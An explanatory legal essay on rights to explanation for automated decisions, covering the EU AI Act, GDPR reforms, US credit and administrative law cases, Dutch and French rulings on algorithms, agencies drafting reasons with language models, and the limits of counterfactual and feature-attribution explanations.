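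The organisation that uses the system (the "deployer" in the Act), rather than its developer, owes her this explanation. The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those for hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, public benefits and asylum claims, but not those for critical infrastructure, such as software that helps run a power grid. Developers can also take a listed system out of the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. EU or national law may restrict the right further. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so people facing fully automated decisions will mostly rely on the GDPR.

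Article 86 may recreate the problem that the SCHUFA ruling solved, because it is worded as if the deployer makes the decision. In CK's case the credit agency ran the software and the phone operator turned her down, so each could argue that Article 86 applies to the other. A court could reject that argument by applying the reasoning in SCHUFA, but the text leaves this open. The article also gives a right to an explanation but not to a human review or a new decision. Someone who believes the deployer has broken the Act can complain to the supervising authority, but she needs another law to have the decision changed.

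It is hard to say whether Article 86 already applies. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved an amendment to simplify the Act (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). The amendment moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. The 2028 date is not relevant to Article 86, which covers only Annex III systems.

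The Commission's proposal for this delay covered the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it took effect in August 2026. But the delayed sections include Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as "high-risk", and without Article 6 it is doubtful that any system yet meets Article 86's description. The more convincing view is therefore that the right is formally in force but nobody can rely on it before December 2027. Even then, the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in service when the rules start, until their design changes significantly, so an old credit model could remain outside Article 86 for years. Systems meant for public authorities have a later deadline.

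### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a second bill, usually called the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. It would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that a controller may make such decisions if a contract, a law or consent provides the grounds. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes this as replacing a prohibition with limited exceptions with a conditional permission.

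The bill would also let a controller treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the same decision. This change would probably matter more than the new structure. At present, a refused borrower can argue that automation is not necessary for her contract, because bank staff assessed loans long before computers existed. The bill would defeat that argument, making automated decisions harder to refuse. People could still ask for explanations, because the bill would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, which are the Court's main reason for requiring them.

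The member states' governments initially rejected the change. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft of 20 February, deleted it, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) confirms. Part of it came back in April. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note to the governments' negotiators, explains that several delegations had asked for a compromise that would keep Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions but put the looser test of necessity in a recital. A further draft from the Council of the European Union (2026), dated 21 May, again framed Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. Its recital 38, in the copy headed *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would allow a controller to automate a decision that a human could also have made. Putting this in a recital could still matter,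 because the Court has just used one to help establish a right to explanation and could use another to allow more automation.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a failed attempt (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). News coverage focused on other subjects. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) describes the GDPR changes on personal data, biometric checks and AI training but does not mention automated decisions. The May draft is therefore a reasonable guide to what the governments want for Article 22, though they may have changed the wording since.

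None of this is law yet, so the existing Article 22 and the Court's rulings still apply. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a June draft from two parliamentary committees that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the governments. On 19 November 2026, a coalition including the French human rights league LDH was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

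The bill's limits on access requests could damage the right to explanation more directly than any version of Article 22. The Commission wanted to let controllers charge for a request, or refuse it, if the person was using their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". That could cover most people who ask a bank to explain a refusal, because their concern is the loan. The Council's drafts are considerably better, since they instead require the controller to demonstrate an "abusive intention". But the May recital's examples include a request made to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", which a lender might cite against an applicant who is preparing to sue.

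EDRi wants the law to state that people need not justify their access requests and that broad or exploratory requests are not abusive, since people cannot know in advance what data a controller holds. Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their employment rights, and reports a European Trade Union Institute study concluding that the bill would weaken workers' data protection.

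### Britain and the United States

Britain has already replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may automate most significant decisions without having to fit one of the old exceptions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. People subject to such decisions have the right to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act's binding text also requires organisations to give them information about the decisions, a duty the EU's Article 22 has never contained. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, but they do not have to follow it.

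American law takes a different approach to refused credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may request them. It must generally notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. These duties are the same whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender may not simply say that she failed to reach the required score, as the Austrian phone operator in effect did.

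The reasons must be ones the lender actually considered, but they can be very short. The regulation's official commentary suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help, and under it a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. A lender that uses a scoring system can choose the reasons in several ways, such as naming the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. These two methods are simple feature attributions with different baselines, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully give the same person different reasons.

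Still, a short, prompt reason can be more useful than a full explanation that takes years of litigation. The regulation's sample form includes the reason "Collection action or judgment". An applicant with a stranger's court judgments on her file would recognise the mistake when she read that reason. If the judgments came from a credit agency's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law, would require the lender to name the agency. She could then get a free copy of the report and dispute the entry.

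## Giving reasons for government decisions that a court can review

Lenders explain refusals because particular statutes require it. Government agencies have a broader duty to give reasons because they exercise public power, and a court cannot tell whether they used it lawfully without knowing why they acted. Reasons also help a person who has lost a benefit decide whether to appeal, and an official who has to write them down may notice that they are weak.

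A reviewing court usually checks the agency's decision rather than deciding the case afresh. It looks at the record, the material the agency had when it acted, to see whether the agency applied the right law, whether the evidence supports its findings and whether the decision follows sensibly from those findings. It also checks that the person affected had a fair chance to respond. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must be offered a hearing before the state stops their payments, and that the decision-maker should state the reasons for the decision and the evidence supporting it.

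Judges developed these rules for agencies whose officials explained their own decisions. Software can separate deciding from explaining. In an invented case, a woman applies to renew her housing allowance. A model scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the risk that the claimant is ineligible, and the agency refuses every claim above 70. Hers scores 83, mostly because she moved three times in a year. The agency then gives a language model her file and the outcome, and instructs it to write a refusal letter. The model finds monthly deposits of $400 in her bank statements and writes that she has undeclared income. Her file also contains a note from her sister, who says the money is a loan. An official signs the letter without opening the file.

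### Chenery and the grounds given at the time

The American rule against defending a government decision with reasons offered later comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for new stock on the same terms as other investors, citing the duties that courts impose on trustees. The Supreme Court found that those duties did not forbid the purchases. The SEC's lawyers then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule against such purchases. The Court accepted that the SEC could have made such a rule, but would not uphold the order on that basis because the SEC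 had not based the order on that reasoning.

An appeals court can uphold a lower court's correct result for a different reason because it has the power to decide the legal question itself. It has no power to decide policy that Congress entrusted to an agency, so judges who supplied a missing policy reason would be doing the agency's job.

The Chenery rule plainly applies when an agency produces new reasons after someone sues, whether a lawyer or a language model writes them. The housing letter is a harder case because it went out with the refusal, so it looks like the grounds given at the time. But the Court referred to the grounds on which "the record discloses that its action was based", so the claimant's protection depends on getting the score into the record. If the record includes the score, the threshold and the time of each step, it will show that the agency refused the claim before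 anyone had considered the deposits. If the agency hands over only the letter and the bank statements, the judge will see an ordinary refusal for undeclared income.

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the majority was merely making the SEC "use more words". He was partly right. The SEC reconsidered, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted when the case returned in 1947, and this time the Court upheld the order. Rewriting an explanation used to take officials some time, during which they might change their minds, but a language model can do it in seconds. A court that sends back a machine-drafted refusal should therefore insist that an official decide the claim again, because a new letter alone would be little evidence that anyone had reconsidered it.

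### State Farm and the link between facts and choice

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs US federal agencies, requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading explanation of those words comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case about car safety. In 1977, the federal road safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, expecting 60% of new cars to have airbags. By 1981, the carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and drivers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency scrapped the requirement after concluding that it might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion.

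The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was arbitrary. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, which it still considered effective, but its statement did not address that option. Industry lawyers raised objections to airbags in court, but the justices disregarded these because the agency had not raised them itself. The Court required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made" and listed four defects that would normally make a decision arbitrary, all of which could occur in the housing case.

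| Defect | How it could arise in the housing refusal |
|---|---|
| The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider | The score counts changes of address, which have no place in the eligibility rules |
| It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem | Nobody considered the sister's note |
| Its explanation runs counter to the evidence | The language model cites a deposit that does not appear in the statements |
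| Its explanation is too implausible to reflect a difference of view or expertise | The letter treats one deposit as proof of a year's income |

A judge could find the last three defects by comparing the letter with the file, but could find the first only if the agency disclosed how the score worked. Judges could once treat a coherent explanation as some evidence that an official had thought about the case. Language models are good at writing text that connects facts to a conclusion, so a fluent letter is now much weaker evidence. An agency could pass much of the State Farm test without anyone having reasoned about the claimant.

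State Farm concerned a general rule, but federal courts apply the same standard to many individual decisions. State law and the federal Constitution, rather than the APA, govern the state agencies that run much of the American welfare system. Many state courts ask similar questions, so the four defects are still a useful checklist.

### Department of Commerce and contrived reasons

In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The evidence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) suggested otherwise. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted it but thought his task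 was to "find the best rationale". Staff approached two offices that do not enforce the Act before Ross himself asked the Attorney General for help.

Five justices held that the only reason Ross gave "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to his department. A different majority, which shared only Chief Justice Roberts with the first, had found the decision reasonable on the evidence. An explanation can therefore satisfy State Farm and still fail because it is not the agency's real reason.

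The language model in the housing case has much the same job as the policy director. For every claim, it receives an outcome and looks for the best rationale. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) similarly compares AI explanations to pretexts, since the stated reason may not be the one the model used.

The housing claimant would still have trouble relying on the census case. The majority said that courts may not reject an agency's stated reason just because it also had unstated ones, and that they should look into officials' thinking only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". The parties in that case had agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record. A person refused a housing allowance will have nothing like that, and the agency may honestly say that it thought its software was summarising the grounds. Justice Clarence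 Thomas, who feared endless litigation about motives, objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

The fear of courts probing officials' motives is less serious when software writes the reasons. If the system's design shows that the drafting model receives the outcome before it writes the reasons, nobody needs to question an official about her state of mind. The majority in Department of Commerce v. New York wanted agencies to offer "genuine justifications" that courts and the public can examine, and a reason invented by software defeats that purpose even if everyone at the agency acted in good faith. But courts look into officials' motives only by exception, and a cautious judge could read that exception literally and demand proof of bad faith.

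### Cases about algorithms

#### The Houston teachers

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program that compared their students' progress on tests with the state average. The district could decline to renew teachers' contracts because of low scores, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its code secret even from the district. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014, as Education Week (2017) reported.

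Teachers facing dismissal had a right to a hearing, where they could bring a representative and cross-examine witnesses, but they could not check their scores. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district never audited the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' own expert also failed to reproduce them, despite having far better access than any teacher had. The district also told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score after finding a mistake, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' ratings.

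Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests after the samples were gone. An appeal court had ruled in their case that a description of the laboratory's methods could not replace a chance to retest the samples. Smith likewise found that a general account of EVAAS did not let a teacher discover an error in her own score. He doubted that a hearing officer could freely disregard a score that the district used to define ineffective teaching.

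Smith allowed the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to go to trial but rejected their other claims, including the argument that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be rational. He wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The district then settled, and AFT, the national teachers' union, reported that the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The case is therefore good authority for a right to check the calculation but offers little support for a right to a better measure. Smith also saw no need to expose SAS's trade secrets. He said that if a secret program is incompatible with a fair hearing, the remedy is to stop using it for dismissals.

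#### AERIUS and SyRI

The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, took a stricter view of disclosure the same month. Dutch authorities used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen farms and other projects would deposit on protected nature areas. Environmental campaigners who challenged permits for livestock farms could not fully check the calculations. The Council held on 17 May 2017 that the government had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software in full, in good time and without being asked, because otherwise citizens could not contest a partly automated decision and judges could not review it. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal commentators had wrongly overlooked this part of the ruling.

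The nitrogen programme eventually ended because of nature protection law, not because of its software. After asking the EU's Court of Justice about that law, the Council ruled in 2019 that the programme could not support permits because it did not protect the sites well enough. The disclosure rule remained in force after the programme ended, and the Dutch Supreme Court had already adopted similar reasoning for computer-assisted property valuations in 2018. The legal scholar Jurgen Goossens, in Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government*, wants legislators to go further and guarantee the quality of automated decisions in advance.

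Dutch administrative courts hear disputes about individual decisions, while civil courts hear challenges to the use of an automated system as such (Verboeket and van den Brink, *Netherlands*, 2026). Campaigners against SyRI, a system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, therefore sued in a civil court. SyRI could combine 17 categories of personal data to pick out people for investigation, and a report on someone could stay on a register for two years without their knowledge.

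The government said SyRI used a simple decision tree, but it kept the risk model and indicators secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to them. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not check the government's description because it had received no objectively verifiable information. It held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (summarised in the court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the campaign groups that sued.

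A SyRI report could not by itself justify a penalty, and the court did not need to decide whether the report was an automated decision under the GDPR. So an agency cannot necessarily escape scrutiny by describing its software as only an aid to investigators. Secrecy also hurt the government's case, since the government had to justify intruding on people's privacy and had withheld the evidence that might have helped it do so. The judges did, however, accept ministers' assurances to parliament that SyRI was not yet using deep learning.

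#### France's limit on self-revising algorithms

AERIUS applied rules that people had written, so the government could publish them. A system that learns from data may have no such rules to publish, and it may change after officials have approved it. The French Constitutional Council addressed this in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, when it reviewed a law that let agencies make some individual decisions entirely by algorithm.

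The Council upheld the law because it contained safeguards. The agency must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the main features of how it works. If it cannot do so without revealing protected secrets, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. Anyone who appeals within the agency is entitled to a new decision that is not based solely on the algorithm. The official body responsible must also understand the system and its changes well enough to explain in detail how the system handled the person's case. The Council concluded that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and approval.

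An agency could still use machine learning under this limit if it trained a model, tested it, froze it and approved each new version. It would also have to explain how the frozen model handled a particular claim, which may be difficult. The limit applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision, so it matters whether the official who signed the housing letter considered the case. An official who signs without opening the file adds nothing to the decision, so a French court would have good grounds to treat it as automated.

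### Two written duties compared

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to good administration, which includes the right to be heard before an adverse decision, access to one's file and "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". The article applies to EU institutions, though national authorities must respect similar general principles when they apply EU law. How much an authority must say depends on the context. The article does not mention automation.

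Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Its requirements increase across four levels of impact. At every level except the lowest, an agency that refuses a benefit must explain in plain language the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and the main factors behind the decision. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

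Under Article 41, a letter refusing the housing claimant because of "undeclared income" does give a reason, so she might have to prove that the reason was wrong or that the agency had not relied on it. Under the Canadian directive, the letter would be defective on its face because it never mentions the score. But the directive is an internal government policy and lacks the force of the Charter, so a breach would not automatically invalidate the refusal.

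### Whether a modest explanation is enough

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that American agencies can use machine learning without major changes to the law. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017) and *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets outsiders see everything, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires an agency to justify what it does. They think the law mostly requires reasoned transparency. An agency could provide it by stating the goal it set for the algorithm, describing the data and showing through tests that the algorithm serves that goal. Courts already defer to agencies on difficult technical questions.

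Coglianese and Lehr make a similar argument about fair hearings. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts have decided how much procedure a person is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of further safeguards and the burden on the government. If an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than officials, this test may favour the algorithm.

Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation can leave hearings in place but remove most of their value. Claimants who do not know which rule the computer applied cannot dispute it, and a hearing officer who trusts computers may not take them seriously. Programmers can also change the law by accident, as in Colorado, where they built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron wanted agencies to keep audit trails and hearing officers to explain in detail why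 they relied on a computer's result. She also pointed out that the usual weighing of costs undervalues challenges to software, because one successful challenge can correct the same mistake in thousands of cases.

Citron and Ryan Calo later made a broader objection in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Legislatures give agencies power because officials have expertise and can exercise judgement, so agencies weaken the case for that power when they hand their decisions to software they do not understand.

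Houston supports Citron on hearings, because the teachers had nearly every traditional procedural right and still could not contest the number that mattered. But it supports Coglianese and Lehr on substance, because Smith accepted a crude measure as rational. The two sides are also partly thinking of different decisions. A well-tested prediction is a good reason for a city to inspect some restaurants before others. But a housing allowance has conditions, and a high risk score is not a finding that a claimant fails to meet them.

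Suppose tests show that 92% of people who score above 70 are ineligible. If the agency refuses all 10,000 people who score that high in a year, it will wrongly refuse 800 of them. Citron has the better argument for decisions like these, because the agency could give all 800 the same accurate account of the system's purpose and performance without telling any of them which condition they had supposedly failed.

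### Agencies that draft with generative AI

American agencies have begun to use language models to draft the justifications themselves. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the US Department of Transportation has planned to write proposed regulations with Google's Gemini and called the effort the "point of the spear" of federal AI use. According to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*, Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

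Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* explains that final rules often run to hundreds of pages and that courts search them for factual and logical errors. This makes drafting them with AI attractive, but former officials quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* warn that judges may overturn rules produced with AI.

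Lawyers disagree about whether the Administrative Procedure Act requires a human to write agency rules. Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, argued on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog that the Act and the cases on it plausibly require substantive human involvement, so an agency could not simply approve a rule written by a model. Another post on the blog argues that nothing in the Act forbids agencies from using computers to gather material or even recommend policies, though it concedes that staff may be unable to confirm that a model's justification reflects how it reached its recommendation. A third post notes that SweetREX, a tool for finding regulations to repeal, runs mainly on Gemini, a commercial model, so the government is unlikely to know fully how the model was trained.

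Coglianese does not extend his defence of algorithms to chatbots. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, he describes Gemini giving results for two college football games that had not started, and he doubts that a chatbot's answer to a policy question could satisfy the APA by itself. This is consistent with the defence he made with Lehr, which covered systems that an agency builds for a defined task and tests on that task. A general chatbot has usually not been tested this way.

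Who wrote a justification seems to matter less than whether the decision was already fixed when it was written. Agency heads have always signed text written by others, and the majority in the census case accepted that they may start with a policy in mind and ask staff to find legal support for it. A machine-written draft is fairly harmless if officials check it against the evidence and remain willing to change the policy, but it becomes a pretext if the outcome is settled and the draft only makes it look justified.

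Federal guidance only partly covers AI-written reasons for government decisions. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires testing, human oversight and a route of appeal for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. The Environmental Protection Agency is piloting generative AI that summarises public comments and drafts replies. According to the National Law Review, the agency says this use is not high-impact because it is not the "principal basis" for its decisions. By the same logic, a welfare agency could exempt the program that writes its refusal letters because a different program produces the score, even though courts review both the letters and the replies to comments as an agency's reasons.

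### A test for one machine-drafted refusal

A judge or appeal officer could combine these rules into five questions about a single refusal.

1. What settled the claim, and when? The agency should produce the score, the threshold, the instructions to the language model and the time at which an official approved the result. If it cannot, the reviewer should give the letter no weight as evidence of why the agency acted.
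2. Does the letter state the grounds that settled the claim? A reason that the software found after the outcome was fixed does not count, however convincing it is.
3. Do the facts support the refusal under the eligibility rules? The reviewer should find every fact in the file, identify the rule that makes it relevant and see whether anyone answered the evidence on the other side.
4. Could the claimant have discovered and corrected a mistake? She needs to know that a score existed and what data went into it, and someone with power to ignore the score must hear her appeal.
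5. If the refusal fails any of these questions, did the law leave only one possible result? American courts sometimes uphold a badly explained decision when the agency had no choice, and sending the case back would then achieve little.

The housing refusal passes only on the first question, and only if the agency kept its logs. The changes of address led to the refusal, but the letter gives the deposits as the reason. Nobody answered the sister's note, and the claimant never learned that she had a score. Nobody has decided whether the deposits are wages or a loan, so the reviewer should cancel the refusal and send the claim to an official who has not seen the score. That official should read the bank statements and the sister's note and decide the claim before asking any software for a draft. If the deposits were undisputed wages that took her over the income limit, the law would require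 a refusal, and the reviewer could let it stand with a corrected letter.

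## Choosing the form of the justification

A duty to give reasons usually leaves their form open. A lender could publish its scoring formula, tell a refused applicant what would have got her approved, or produce tests showing that the formula predicts repayment well. She could use each of these to challenge some mistakes and would miss others. The differences are easiest to see in an invented credit score that anyone can work out by hand:

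Score = 20 + 0.8 × income + 3 × years at address − 10 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of euros a year, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 60. One applicant earns €35,000, has lived at her address for two years and has one missed payment on file. Her score is 20 + 28 + 6 − 10 = 44, so she is 16 points short.

### Counterfactual explanations

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software alters the applicant's details until the result changes, while keeping them as close as possible to the originals. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this as a way to explain decisions without disclosing the model, and the EU's Court of Justice has since suggested that something similar might satisfy the GDPR. They recognised that several counterfactuals can be true at once and thought a varied set would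 often be more informative than the closest one. The lender could truthfully tell this applicant that she would have passed with any of these:

- an income of €55,000 (16 more points);
- no missed payment and two more years at her address (10 + 6);
- no missed payment and an income of €42,500 (10 + 6);
- six more years at her address (18).

Which of these changes is closest to the applicant's actual details depends on how many euros count as equal to a year. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that the data alone cannot settle this, so somebody has to choose a scale. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would want the change that is easiest for the applicant, but the lender seldom knows which one that is, and the applicant may not know until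 she has tried to get a pay rise.

A counterfactual also assumes everything else stays the same. Suppose she takes the lender's advice and finds a job paying €55,000 in another city. Moving resets her years at address to zero, so her new score is 20 + 44 + 0 − 10 = 54, and the lender refuses her again. Barocas and colleagues give a similar example in which a better-paid job shortens the applicant's length of employment.

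Counterfactuals are even less reliable as grounds for a challenge. Suppose the missed payment belongs to somebody else. If the lender mentions only her income, she may never discover the error. If she does, removing the payment raises her score only to 54, which is still a refusal, and the lender can truthfully reply that the mistake didn't change the outcome. But the correction also lowers the income she needs to be approved from €55,000 to €42,500.

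Suppose the lender has also recorded two years at her address instead of four. Correcting that error alone gives 50, but correcting both gives 60 and she passes. A reviewer who tested each mistake separately would wrongly dismiss both, so the lender should correct the whole file before recalculating. Huang and Grote call counterfactuals an inefficient tool for finding errors in data. A list of what the lender has on file would help her more.

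*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that nearly all existing tools produce a single family of sufficient reasons. These tools report a change that would be enough to alter the decision, but the applicant may not need to make that particular change. In this example no single change is necessary, since a high enough income makes up for anything else.

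### Feature attributions

LIME and SHAP are two popular ways to calculate a feature attribution for a complex model. LIME measures how the output responds to small changes around the applicant's case, and SHAP compares her with a reference group. With a formula this simple, each detail's share of the gap between her score and the baseline is its weight multiplied by her difference from the baseline on that detail. Here is the same score of 44 measured against three different people.

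| Baseline person | Their score | Income | Years at address | Missed payments | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €45,000, five years, none missed | 71 | −8 | −9 | −10 | −27 |
| €55,000, two years, one missed | 60 | −16 | 0 | 0 | −16 |
| €35,000, four years, none missed | 60 | 0 | −6 | −10 | −16 |

The "main reason" depends on whom the applicant is compared with, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. Her main problem is her missed payment when she is compared with the person who scored 71, but it is entirely her income when she is compared with the person on €55,000. Income plays no part when she is compared with the person who earns the same as she does.

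American lenders have this choice because the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the consumer finance regulator's official commentary, accepts either all applicants or those who only just passed as the baseline. If the average applicant earned €45,000, had spent five years at one address and had missed no payments, the lender would list missed payments first. If applicants who only just passed were typically like the person on €55,000, it would list only income. The commentary requires lenders to give every principal reason, but the method they use largely determines which reasons are principal.

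Attributions have one advantage over counterfactuals for an applicant who wants to complain. Barocas and colleagues explain that the American methods identify the applicant's worst weaknesses, while a counterfactual identifies a convenient way to pass. A lender using a counterfactual may advise her to earn more without mentioning that it held a missed payment against her. But even an attribution that includes the missed payment does not show how the lender combined it with everything else, or why it counts at all.

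### When the explainer is the opponent

In all these examples the lender picks the explanation, knowing that the applicant may use it against the lender. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this makes after-the-fact explanations of complex models unsuitable for disputes. A bank answering a refused customer has an interest in giving the explanation that is hardest to challenge, whereas engineers debugging their own model all want the most informative one. The bank can do this without lying, because many explanations are defensible and nothing about a complex model makes one of them uniquely correct.

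Bordt and colleagues demonstrated how much freedom the bank would have:

- **Method.** They applied four attribution methods to one person's result from one model that predicts income. SHAP gave the first of 12 inputs a large share, while another method ranked the ninth highest.
- **Choice of counterfactual.** On a standard set of German credit data with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.
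- **Model.** They trained two types of model on the same credit data and took a typical person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other.
- **Reference group.** In a small artificial example, changing the comparison group moved almost the whole attribution from one input to another.

In one comparison, the SHAP explanations for a model that classified breast cancer cases with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for a model trained on randomly shuffled answers. A sensible-looking attribution is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything.

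A regulator could require every lender to use the same explanation method and baseline. That would remove some of the lender's freedom, but the lender would still choose the model, and two equally accurate models can yield different explanations. Bordt and colleagues recommend testing the model instead. To check whether the explanations have any connection to the decisions, an examiner must be able to run the model on cases she chooses. Once she can do that, she will learn more by looking directly for unfair decisions than by studying the explanations.

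Their conclusion that such explanations are "either trivial or harmful" in disputes is too strong. An applicant who learns that court judgments counted against her can object that the judgments are someone else's, whatever baseline the lender used. But the lender may be able to give another truthful explanation that leaves the judgments out.

Huang and Grote propose giving applicants a small share of the examiner's power by letting them test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. The applicant in the example could remove the missed payment and learn that she would still fail, then also change her time at her address to four years and learn that she would pass. Her opponent would no longer choose the counterfactual. Lenders will object that this exposes their models, and Barocas and colleagues agree that enough exploration eventually would. If the lender replied with exact scores,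 three questions would be enough to expose this formula, because the applicant could change one detail at a time and work out its weight. Yes-or-no answers would reveal much less, and she could still use them to show that her errors mattered.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin proposes to stop using models that need a separate explanation. If an explanation matched a complex model in every case, the lender could use the explanation in place of the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong for one person in ten. This argument holds against the simplified copies that many explanation methods build, but not against counterfactuals, which a lender can confirm by running the model. Rudin objects to counterfactuals mostly because nobody knows which one suits the applicant.

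Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors as input, and its calculation is secret. A machine-learning program called CORELS produced a list of three rules that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant could check the list's prediction in a minute, and could also object to the rule that treats young men differently from young women.

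Short models also reduce the chance of clerical error. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and number of offences.

CORELS chooses the list of rules that minimises the fraction of past cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Other programs produce point systems like the credit score above, except that the computer chooses the factors and the points.

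#### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin argues that, contrary to a common belief, readable models can predict as well as others, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as loan applications. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Readable results helped the team find faults in the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

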